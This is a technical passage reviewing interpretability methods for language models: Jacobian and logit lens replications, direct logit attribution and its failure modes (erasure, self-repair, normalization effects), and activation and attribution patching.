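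They also used different scores. For readings, they took the harmonic mean of the concept's ranks, which gives most weight to the best ranks. For example, ranks of 1 and 100 have a harmonic mean of about 2. For swaps, they measured the change in the probability of the new correct answer. The table shows their results alongside the lead that Gurnee and colleagues reported.

| Prompt set | Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens in Claude | Nanda's result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
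|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | substantial | replicated, for both readings and swaps |
| Typo | substantial | replicated |
| Association | modest | low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success |
| Multihop | modest | weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better |
| Poetry | substantial | failed |
| Arithmetic | substantial | failed |

Nanda argues for association because the test accepted only one word per prompt, and related words ranked far above unrelated ones. He may well be right, but he reached this judgement after seeing the scores. A fairer test would accept several words per prompt, chosen beforehand.

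The multihop result is more of a problem, because two-step facts are the main evidence that models compute with the concepts the lens shows. Nanda suspects that the questions given to Qwen were too easy, and that the intermediate concept and the answer had related directions. In a simple example, "France" is (1, 0, 0), "Italy" is (0, 1, 0), and a capital is its country plus (0, 0, 1), so "Paris" is (1, 0, 1) and "Rome" is (0, 1, 1). A hidden state of (1, 0, 1) has an inner product of 2 with "Paris" and 1 with "Rome". Swapping "France" for "Italy" turns the state into (0, 1, 1), which reverses the two values and changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", although the model never looked up a capital.

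In Claude, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against this explanation. The Qwen replication did not find this difference, so its successful multihop swaps are only weak evidence on whether Qwen works in two steps.

Nanda blames the poetry and arithmetic results on either mistakes in the replication or the weaker model, but didn't test which. He is still persuaded that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens, mainly by Gurnee and colleagues' own comparison and by how few resources the lens takes to build. He thinks it will suggest explanations for strange behaviour that a researcher hadn't considered, but he expects many false positives and wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. He expects errors to do more harm in interventions than in readings, because an imperfect direction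 removes only part of a concept, and increasing the strength to compensate also increases the error.

The replication also found that on ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and puns, the lens showed tokens meaning "what does it mean". These are among the Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary that stand for whole phrases. Steering the model away from them made it more likely to miss the point. It normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but in one example after steering, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The researchers chose prompts based on how strongly the tokens appeared and tested only two per category. Removing the tokens' directions, rather than steering against them, had little effect, so the tokens may be a by-product of confusion and not part of how the model resolves it.

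### A pre-registered test on four open models

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens under stricter rules. For each model, they chose the layers and hypotheses using one set of facts and recorded them before collecting data on another set. To study conformity, they had the model complete a statement such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", which requires the unstated concept "Spain". Three scripted participants then insisted on a wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model answered again.

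Ni and Zou checked whether each lens's top 100 tokens just before the second answer included the original concept. They then subtracted the hit rate for an unrelated concept of the same kind, such as another country. A lens that shows country names whenever a question is about countries could do well on pass@k, but it gains nothing on this measure. The table shows the results for cases where the model gave in to the majority.

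| Model | Layers tested | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 of 32 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52–55 of 64 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 32 and 34–40 of 42 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17–23 of 32 | 0.03 | below 0.03 |

The strong result in the first row rests on only about 50 cases, because Qwen3.5-4B gave in on just 8 percent of questions. The Jacobian lens's low figure for Llama rose to 0.25 when Ni and Zou hid Llama's own earlier answer from the model, so the low figure doesn't mean that the lens can't read Llama.

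The choice of layers also favoured the Jacobian lens. For Qwen3.6-27B, Ni and Zou's original rule selected only layer 62 of 64, where both lenses read the concept equally well. They replaced it with a rule that picked layers where the Jacobian lens had beaten the logit lens on the first set of facts, and used the new rule for Llama too. On these two models, the test can therefore show only that the Jacobian lens keeps an advantage it already had when the model gives in.

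Gemma is the fairest comparison, because Ni and Zou chose its layers without looking at the logit lens and predicted that the Jacobian lens would have no advantage. When Gemma answered alone, the advantage was small (0.82 against 0.78). The gap was large only after Gemma had changed its answer under pressure, when its output no longer matched the concept.

Even then, without the top-100 cutoff, the logit lens also ranked the original concept above the unrelated one, by about as much as the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.6-27B and by slightly more in Gemma. The Jacobian lens's advantage was in ranking the concept high enough to count as a hit. This matters to someone who reads the top of the list, but 100 entries is already a lot to read. Ni and Zou had first planned to use the top 10, but with that cutoff no layer of Qwen3.5-4B met their standard.

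In a further exploratory test, they added the original concept's direction to the hidden state of models that had changed their answers under pressure. This restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma, although the concept was about as readable in Gemma as in the larger Qwen model.

### The failure on GPT-2

The Jacobian lens's worst result came from an informal test by a self-described beginner. The test used the two smallest GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's top next token on 60 prompts. On the smaller model, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers. Its median rank for the token was between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's was in the thousands at early layers. On the larger model, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the two were practically tied at the remaining one.

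A simple programming error is unlikely. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced the averaged Jacobian, and its gradients matched numerical estimates. Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 changed almost nothing.

Part of the logit lens's success came from favoring common words regardless of the text. GPT-2's final step adds a constant to each token's score, and this constant had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so it raises common words in every reading from either lens. Without the constant, the right token's median rank at the first layer tested worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still did better at every layer. A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would put the right one at about 25,000, so the Jacobian lens's rank of 40,992 was worse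 than chance. Noise alone wouldn't do that, which suggests that something systematic distorted its fitted matrix.

The first few positions of each sequence are a likely cause of the Jacobian lens's poor results. Leaving out the first 16 during fitting improved its typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. The lens still lost every comparison, but no other change helped as much.

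Another attempted fix shows that such ranks can mislead. Keeping only the largest 1 percent of the matrix's entries made the Jacobian lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. A lens that always predicts common tokens will often be right about the next one, so it can win this test without decoding anything.

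The test also measured how much probability each lens gave to tokens up to five places ahead. On the smaller model, the Jacobian lens did worse by 8 to 9 nats, a factor of several thousand in probability, even though it averages over later positions, which might be expected to help. On the larger model, the gap was 5 nats for the nearest token and about 7 for the furthest. The write-up concludes that the problem grows with model size, but in these figures the gap was smaller in the larger model at every distance.

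### What could explain the differences

The choice of measure explains much of the conflict over GPT-2. The test measured how well the lenses predict the next token, not whether they reveal intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens also trails at next-token prediction on Claude. The result for later tokens is harder to dismiss, but a state may make "spider" ten times more likely to appear at some later point and still leave it far less likely than "the" at any particular position.

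Leaving out early positions when fitting the lens made no meaningful difference in Sonnet 4.5 but a large one in GPT-2, so a procedure tuned on Claude may need adjusting for other models.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, looked at which pairs of positions should count towards the average. They fitted lenses for Qwen3-8B on 200 examples and tested them on the same six kinds of task. They scored each lens by its number of hits, meaning places across all layers and positions where an intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. The standard lens averaged 18.7. Using only the 20 percent of position pairs with the largest derivatives raised this to 22.1, but using only the top 1 percent lowered it to 16.5. The gain was uneven, with more hits on arithmetic and none on multihop. They describe the work as unfinished. They didn't test a logit lens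 or a tuned lens, so their results don't show which kind of lens is best on Qwen.

Later positions seem to help the Jacobian lens on Qwen3-8B, but they aren't the main source of its readings. When Yan and colleagues counted only effects at the same position, the lens's score fell from 18.7 to 17.1. It fell to 15.0 when they counted only effects at other positions. These results seem to weigh against Nanda's claim that later positions account for most of the lens's lead over the logit lens.

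It is also unclear in theory why gradients should beat the tuned lens at all. Nanda's explanation is that a fitted map includes whatever later layers usually compute from a concept, whereas a tiny change in the hidden state doesn't trigger that extra computation. But Yan and colleagues use Stein's lemma to show that if the hidden states follow a normal distribution and determine the output, the average Jacobian equals the matrix that linear regression would give, so the difference Nanda describes would not exist.

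The two accounts are compatible if hidden states are far from normally distributed. In the earlier example, a unit outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 3. Suppose the input is 0 in nine contexts out of ten and 5 in the tenth. Regression fits a line from (0, 0) to (5, 2), with a slope of 0.4. The derivative is 0 in nine contexts and 1 in the tenth, so its average is 0.1. Regression therefore includes the full effect of a concept that is rarely present but strong when it is, while the average derivative includes much less of it. Real hidden states do seem to be distributed this way. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe activity in the J-space as "spiky" and highly non-Gaussian.

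The departure from a normal distribution also causes error. Yan and colleagues found that this error and the error from treating a nonlinear model as linear both grow with distance from the output. This would help explain why the lens fails in early layers.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) predicts that averaging should help the lens in the middle of a deep model, where it strongly favours widely used concepts, but hardly at all near the output. In the paper's mathematical model, an effect that grows at a rate χ per layer over the T remaining layers enters the average with a weight proportional to e^(Tχ), and effects that persist across token positions and contexts count for more. With χ = 0.1, this factor is 55 when 40 layers remain and 1.6 when 5 remain. The prediction matches the narrowing gap between the lenses in Sonnet 4.5 and the tie at layer 62 of Qwen3.6-27B.

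Depth and size don't explain the differences between models. In Ni and Zou's test, the lens did far better on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen than on the 27-billion-parameter one, which has twice as many layers. It did worst on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The ranking is rough because the tests used different layers and prompt formats, but it doesn't support a simple rule that bigger models are easier to read. The model's family or training may matter more, but no experiment has yet varied these while keeping the rest fixed.

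Model size could still matter indirectly, because no lens can show an intermediate step that the model doesn't take. Ni and Zou kept only facts for which a model correctly answered both single-step questions and the combined question, which left 3 to 9 percent of their collection, depending on the model. The smallest GPT-2 would probably answer all three correctly for far fewer facts. Even a search for intermediate concepts in GPT-2 might therefore find nothing, whichever lens was used.

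## How does direct logit attribution credit components, and when is it wrong?

A lens reads a hidden state as a whole, so even a perfect lens wouldn't show which heads and MLPs produced the state's content. Direct logit attribution credits individual components by splitting a token's logit into one contribution from each. The contributions add up to the logit, but they don't fully explain the output, which can depend heavily on a component with no contribution and hardly at all on one with a large contribution.

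### Splitting a logit into contributions

The final hidden state h is the sum of the embedding and everything the heads and MLPs add at that position. Call these terms c₁, c₂ and so on. The final normalization divides h by a scale σ, and the token's logit is the inner product of the result with the token's unembedding row w:

logit = (w · h) / σ = (w · c₁) / σ + (w · c₂) / σ + …

Each term on the right is one component's contribution. (The normalization also has learned weights, which one can multiply into w beforehand.)

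*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives this sum and states its one condition, that σ keeps its value from the normal run. But σ depends on h, so removing a component would change it. GPT-2's LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, but that step is linear and doesn't affect the split.

In the "Paris" and "Rome" example, the final state (1, 7) is the sum of the halfway state (7, 1) and the later layers' addition (−6, 6), and the scale is 5. The contributions are:

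| | "Paris" | "Rome" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway state | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Later layers | −2.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Final logit | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

### Why researchers compare two tokens

The later layers contributed 0 to the logit of "Rome" and −2.4 to the logit of "Paris", so attributing the "Rome" logit alone gives them no credit. Attributing the difference between the two logits credits them with 0 − (−2.4) = 2.4. The halfway state contributed −1.2 to that difference, so the final logit of "Rome" was 1.2 higher than that of "Paris".

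Softmax is another reason to use differences. If a component adds 3 to every logit, the probabilities don't change, but attribution to any single token would still credit the component with 3. In a difference, the 3 cancels. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) note in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that the difference between two tokens' logits also equals the difference between their log probabilities. A lead of 1.2 therefore makes "Rome" about 3.3 (e^1.2) times as probable as "Paris".

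However, the result depends on the rival token. The later layers helped "Rome" against one rival but contributed −1.2 to it relative to "the". When there is no obvious rival, researchers subtract an average logit. Datta and colleagues use the mean of the two most probable wrong answers, while McGrath and colleagues use the mean over the whole vocabulary.

### Finding the heads that name "Mary"

The best-known use of these ideas is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences that repeat one of two names. For example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences generated from templates, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable.

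To find the heads that affect the output directly, they replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. Only the final output and the MLPs on the way there received the replacement, so other heads couldn't react to it. Replacing head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the correct name's lead. Replacing 10.7 or 11.10 increased it, so these two heads normally reduce that lead.

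To see what the heads write, they then used the idea behind direct logit attribution and took the inner product of each head's output with the unembedding rows of the two names. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. They concluded that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy the name they attend to, and called them Name Movers. The inner products leave out the final normalization, but they report getting similar results when they tried to include it.

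Direct attribution misses much of the same circuit. The Name Movers attend to "Mary" because four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer their attention away from "John". That influence passes through the Name Movers, so direct attribution doesn't credit the four heads for it. The full circuit has 26 heads, and tracing most of them requires methods that measure indirect effects.

### When one component erases another

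Suppose head A adds 6 to a token's logit, head B removes 5 of what A wrote, and an MLP adds 3. The logit is 4, and direct logit attribution gives contributions of 6, −5 and 3. A has the largest contribution, but removing it lowers the logit only from 4 to 3, because B then has nothing to remove.

The 6 correctly measures A's direct effect, which is how much the logit would fall if A were removed and everything else were held fixed. B would still contribute −5, so the logit would fall from 4 to −2. A's total effect, which includes the change in B's contribution, is 1. Unlike contributions, total effects need not add up to the logit. Here they are 1 for A, −5 for B and 3 for the MLP, which add up to −1 rather than 4.

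Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a real case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model that Neel Nanda trained for interpretability research. They measured how much of a head's output b remains in a later state a with the ratio

(a · b) / (b · b)

For example, if a head writes (3, 4) and a later component adds (−2.7, −3.6), then (0.3, 0.4) remains and the ratio is 0.1.

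For one head in the first layer, L0H2, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed a median of 90.7 percent of its output. To check that these six heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers subtracted its output from the information the heads copy. The ratio then stayed at 0.91.

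The erasure also distorts the attributions. Janiak and colleagues calculated contributions to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens at every position in 30 samples of training text. When L0H2 had a large contribution, the six heads tended to have a large one with the opposite sign (a correlation of −0.70). On average, they cancelled about 61 percent of L0H2's contribution.

The team then looked for prompts on which attribution would give L0H2 undeserved credit. They chose four tokens whose unembedding rows align with the head's output and wrote a prompt that each token would naturally continue. For example, the model continues "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and attribution credits L0H2 with raising the logit for "bottom" relative to "top". This credit hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, although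 the same replacement strongly changed the contributions of the other heads they tested.

So L0H2 can't be using the prompt to choose "bottom". A constant push towards "bottom" could still affect the output, but the erasure makes that unlikely, since most of the push is gone by the third layer. This example covers one head in a very small model, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

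Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers. If the answer is "bottom" for some prompts and "top" for others, a constant push toward one answer helps in one group and hurts in the other, so its average contribution is close to zero. Their analysis also isolates the part of the erasing heads' output that depends on L0H2. Another remedy is to add that part to the original contribution, which gives a net figure, such as 6 − 5 = 1 for head A. This requires already knowing which components do the erasing.

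### When later components compensate

Wang and colleagues found a different problem when they disabled all three Name Movers. The correct name's lead fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had started to copy the name, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest Backup Name Movers. Ablation therefore suggests that the model works almost as well without the Name Movers, even though attribution shows that they supply the answer in the normal run.

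McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone would have done. They had expected at least as much damage, since the removal might also disrupt later layers. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

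The late MLPs also changed. They normally lowered the logit of the leading token, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted this token was missing. At middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that such backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout.

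They also show with two toy models why an ablation can't distinguish compensation from erasure. Suppose a component contributes 4 to a logit in both models:

| | Later component, normal run | Later component, first one removed | Logit in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Compensation | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Attribution gives the first component 4 in both models, and removing that component changes neither model's output. But its contribution never reaches the output in the erasing model, while it supplies the whole answer in the compensating model. The two cases differ in the later component's contribution during the normal run, so it is worth looking for large negative contributions downstream before trusting a large positive one.

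Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended these tests to single heads and ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This definition also counts erasure as self-repair. If a later component normally cancels 70 percent of a head's contribution, removing the head also removes the cancellation, and that 70 percent is counted as self-repair.

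Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied so much between tokens that Rushing and Nanda reject any simple rule, such as a fixed repair rate of 70 percent. Sometimes the prediction even improved after they removed a helpful head. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but which neurons did so varied between tokens. In a test on one head of Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers for more than 16 percent of the tokens. This variation makes it hard to correct ablation results for self-repair with a formula.

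### What each measure answers

Direct logit attribution measures how much a component's output added to the logit in a particular run, given what the other components did. Ablation measures how much the logit would change if that output were missing and later components could react. Rushing and Nanda argue that if a head has a large direct effect but the model fully compensates for its removal, it isn't clear what the head's "true effect" is.

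Which number to use depends on the question. The Name Movers explain how GPT-2 produced "Mary" in a normal run, even though removing them causes only a 5 percent drop. For someone who wants to stop GPT-2 from producing "Mary", the 5 percent is the relevant number, because removing only the Name Movers would barely help.

Ablation also has a weakness, because it can create internal states that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda suspect that some self-repair is just a side effect of this. They are less worried about searches for circuits, where a researcher only needs to know whether a component matters. A few components matter far more than the rest and usually stand out even after partial repair, though borderline ones may be misclassified.

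### Effects through the normalization scale

Some self-repair happens without any later head or MLP. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the state, removing it shortens the state. The normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every other contribution. If σ is the scale before the removal, σ′ the scale after it and d the head's direct contribution, the change in the logit is

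(σ/σ′ − 1) × logit − (σ/σ′) × d

This is Rushing and Nanda's formula for the case where the replacement output contributes nothing. With a logit of 10, a contribution of 0.5 and a scale ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2 percent change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. The formula also applies to logit differences, which are usually smaller than logits. For a difference of 3, the change is 0.06 − 0.51 = −0.45, which is closer in size to the head's contribution of 0.5.

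When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of a last-layer head in Pythia-160M with its output on other text, the normalization scale shrank on 91 percent of the tokens where the head contributed most. When they replaced the output with zeros, the scale shrank on all of those tokens. They attribute around 30 percent to the normalization, but they describe this figure both as a share of the self-repair and as a share of the head's direct effect, and they treat it as a rough indication. They suggest avoiding replacement with zeros, or holding the scale fixed during an ablation.

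Other components act mainly through the scale in normal runs. Nanda had listed this among the failures that a better translation between layers wouldn't fix. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last MLP of several models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. These neurons have unusually large weights despite weight decay, which suggests they do something useful. They write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding barely reads. The smallest GPT-2 has only about a dozen such directions out of 768 dimensions.

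Suppose a state has three entries, and the unembedding rows are (1, 0, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1, 0) for "Rome". The state (5, 1, 1) has a scale of √(27/3) = 3, so "Paris" leads by 4/3 and gets a probability of 79 percent. A neuron then adds 6 to the third entry, which gives (5, 1, 7). The scale rises to √(75/3) = 5, the lead shrinks to 4/5, and the probability of "Paris" falls to 69 percent. Direct logit attribution gives the neuron a contribution of 0 to both tokens, even though the neuron lowered the probability of "Paris".

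Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting neurons to their average activation, once with the scale free to change and once with it fixed. For 100 random neurons, the effect on the model's loss was about the same either way. For six entropy neurons in the smallest GPT-2, the effect was much smaller with the scale fixed, in some cases only a small fraction of the full effect. These neurons change how confident a model is but rarely which token it ranks first, so missing them matters little when explaining the top answer and much more when studying why a model is confident or unsure.

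The same team found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Direct logit attribution detects these neurons, but their contribution cancels in the logit difference between two equally common names. Attributing that difference, a method that suits the "Mary" and "John" task, would therefore miss them.

### Heads that lower the right answer

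The two heads that work against "Mary" make that prediction worse, but training may have kept them because they improve predictions on other text. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

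To measure how much of the head's role copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does. They then compared the resulting change in the output, measured by KL divergence, with the change from removing the head's whole direct effect. By this measure, copy suppression accounted for 76.9 percent of that effect. The head lowers the model's loss overall, but in the "Mary" task it suppresses a copied word that happens to be correct. Its negative contribution there is accurate, but it would be wrong to call the head's behavior an error based on one task.

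Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair that Wang and colleagues found. Without the Name Movers, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the two negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to those two heads. The rest comes from other mechanisms, including the backup heads.

Datta and colleagues argue that late suppression also explains why language models are bad at counting letters. They tested open models with up to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The models were about as accurate as guessing among 1, 2 and 3, which would be right 33 percent of the time. Yet linear probes recovered the count from the hidden state at the word's last token with over 80 percent accuracy in most layers, even when the model's answer was wrong. The probes did worse at the end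 of the prompt, where the model has to answer, though the team tested that position only in Qwen2.5-3B.

They then used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", they attributed 9 percentage points of suppression to the last layer's attention heads, 8 to its MLP and 4 to the previous layer's MLP. In LLaMA3.2-3B, they attributed 7.5 points to the last MLP and almost none to the heads.

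This measure doesn't establish suppression, because the gap also grows when the wrong answer gains more than the right one. Suppose both start near zero, and the last layer raises the wrong answer to 50 percent and the right one to 20. The gap grows by about 30 points, although the layer has made the right answer more likely. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the gap combines the changes in both answers. They also averaged the gap over prompts that the model got wrong, where the final gap has to favour the wrong answer.

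Direct logit attribution could show whether the last layers lower the correct count or mainly raise the habitual answer, if one calculated their contributions to "1", "2" and "3" separately and compared each with the average over the vocabulary. Activation patching gives some independent support for suppression in Qwen2.5-3B. When the researchers took one last-layer head's output from a prompt the model answered correctly and inserted it into a run on an altered prompt, the original prompt's correct answer became less favoured. But the probes show only that the count can be decoded, so there still isn't good evidence that these models compute the right answer and then override it.

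### Removing the normalization

The normalization is the only approximation in direct logit attribution, so removing it makes the contributions exact. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the changing scale in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, which makes the LayerNorm linear. Replacing every scale at once ruined the models, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model a little after each replacement. The training took 300 steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest.

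They then compared each head's attribution with its direct effect after recalculating the scale. To get the latter, they subtracted the head's output from the final state, repeated the normalization and unembedding, and measured the change in the correct token's logit. The average error, as a share of the average size of the effect, was:

| Smallest GPT-2 | Error of direct logit attribution |
|---|---|
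| Original | 49% |
| Same training, LayerNorm kept | 58% |
| LayerNorm removed | 0% |

The zero follows from the mathematics and would hold for any model with a fixed scale. The 49 percent is more informative because it shows how much error researchers have been accepting when they treat the scale as constant. But that figure is for the logit of a single token. The error from rescaling is proportional to the quantity being studied, so it may be smaller for the difference between the logits of two likely tokens.

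A fixed scale doesn't solve the other problems. The direct effect in this comparison includes changes in the normalization, but not in the later heads and MLPs. If head B erases most of what head A writes, attribution in a model without LayerNorm still gives A a contribution of 6. Attribution patching, which approximates activation patching using less compute, didn't become more accurate with a fixed scale either, which suggests that its errors come from other nonlinear parts of the model.

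Removing LayerNorm hurt performance only modestly on most text. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection, perplexity was 3 to 10 percent higher than for the best version that kept LayerNorm. On the unfiltered Pile, the largest model failed so badly on a very small number of sequences that its average loss rose from 2.4 to 130, although its median loss barely changed. Baroni and colleagues found that longer training didn't close the gap with models that had the same training but kept LayerNorm.

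Many purposes don't require retraining the model. The recalculation that Baroni and colleagues used as their standard works on any model and requires little more than repeating the last two steps. In the three-entry example, it correctly shows that the neuron lowered the probability of "Paris" from 79 to 69 percent. However, effects calculated this way no longer add up to the logit. Removing LayerNorm is mainly useful when exact direct effects must also add up to the logit.

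The retrained models also work differently from the originals. In the medium-sized GPT-2, average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, which means the model became more confident. Its confidence also matched its accuracy less well. Disabling its three strongest entropy neurons no longer had any effect, because they act by changing a scale that is now fixed. Attribution in such a model is exact partly because retraining removed a mechanism the original uses, so its results are only hypotheses about the original until someone tests them there.

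## Which attribution methods count indirect effects?

Suppose a model has to complete "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain". At the position of "Barcelona", an MLP adds the vector (4, 0), which stands for 4 units of "Spain" and none of "China". At the end of the prompt, a later head attends to "Barcelona" with a weight of 0.5 and so copies half of this vector, which puts "Spain" 2 logits ahead of "China". Direct logit attribution assigns the whole lead to the head and none to the MLP, because the MLP writes to the residual stream only at the position of "Barcelona". But without the MLP, the head would have nothing to copy. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that every component at an earlier position has a direct effect of zero.

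Activation patching counts indirect effects because the later layers are recomputed from the changed activation. It is slow on large models, so most alternatives either estimate its result from gradients or rewrite the model's calculation as a sum.

### Activation patching

To use activation patching for attribution, a researcher replaces each component's activation in turn with its value from a contrasting prompt and measures the change in a score M, such as the difference between two tokens' logits.

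On the contrasting prompt "City: Beijing, Country:", the MLP adds (0, 4). Patching this into the Barcelona run makes the head copy (0, 2), so the lead of "Spain" falls from 2 to −2, an effect of −4. Patching the head's output also has an effect of −4. The MLP and the head lie on the same route to the output, so their effects overlap and can't be added.

The contrasting prompt determines which components the method can find. These two prompts have the same format, so a head that detects when a country should come next has about the same output in both, and patching it has little effect. Using an unrelated text as the contrasting prompt would reveal this head, but it would also change much else.

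What the test shows also depends on the direction of the copy. Copying from the contrasting prompt into the original one tests whether a component's normal value is necessary for the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether that value is sufficient to restore it. If two heads can each supply "Spain" on their own, replacing one of them leaves the answer unchanged, but inserting either into the Beijing run restores "Spain". If both heads are needed, replacing either one removes the answer, and inserting only one doesn't restore it. Kramár and colleagues mostly copied from the contrasting prompt, and note that both directions are common.

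The main drawback of patching is the amount of computation, since every component needs its own forward pass for every pair of prompts. Patching every neuron at every position in Chinchilla 70B would take 2.7 billion passes for one pair of 1,024-token prompts.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces all these runs with an estimate. If a is a component's value on the original prompt and a′ its value on the contrasting one, the estimate is

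(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

where the gradient comes from the original prompt. One forward pass on each prompt gives the values, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all components at once.

In the Barcelona example, the head copies half of what the MLP adds, so the gradient of the lead with respect to the MLP's output is (0.5, −0.5). The patch changes that output by (−4, 4), so the estimate is −2 − 2 = −4. This is exactly right, but only because the patch left the attention weight at 0.5, so the score depended linearly on the MLP's output.

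Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They ranked the components by estimated effect, then measured the actual effects of the highest-ranked ones by patching them. This reveals which effects were overestimated, but a component whose effect was underestimated may rank too low to be tested. They found two common causes of these underestimates.

Saturation was the more frequent cause in their attention tests. An attention weight comes from a softmax, which is nearly flat when one token already gets almost all the attention. Suppose a head's attention is split between two tokens, and the relevant one's score is 6 higher. Its attention weight is 0.998, and the slope is only 0.0025. If a patch lowers the difference in scores by 8, to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The gradient estimate of that change is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02.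 If the head adds 4 logits at full attention, the true effect is −3.5 logits and the estimate is −0.08.

The other cause is cancellation, as when one head adds 6 to a logit and a later head removes 5 of it. If the gradient overestimates the removal by 20 percent, the first head's estimated effect is 6 − 6 = 0 instead of 1, and the head drops out of the ranking.

Their improved method, AtP\*, makes one change for each problem. For the vectors that determine a head's attention, it recalculates the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. In the saturation example, this gives the true change in the weight, −0.88, and therefore the right effect. Doing this for every head and position takes less computation than two more forward passes.

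To reduce cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the cancellation example has four layers. Blocking the layer with the later head gives 6, and blocking any other layer gives 0, so the component's score is 6/3 = 2. Its true effect is 1, but a score of 2 is enough to bring the component back into the ranking.

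Some evidence suggests that cancellation caused the misses. For the three neurons that benefited most from this step, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect. The ratio was 5.35 for one and 12.2 for another, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused that miss, it must have been a different kind, perhaps between two indirect routes.

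AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining ones to calculate, at a chosen confidence level, how large a missed effect could be. They also found that cancellation depends strongly on which pair of prompts is used. It therefore matters less in averages over many pairs, and for those they recommend leaving out the repeated backward passes.

### How large is the error?

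Kramár and colleagues judged the estimates by how quickly they could be used to find the most important components, and did not report how close the estimated effect sizes were to the true ones. Later work has focused on the accuracy of those sizes and found less encouraging results.

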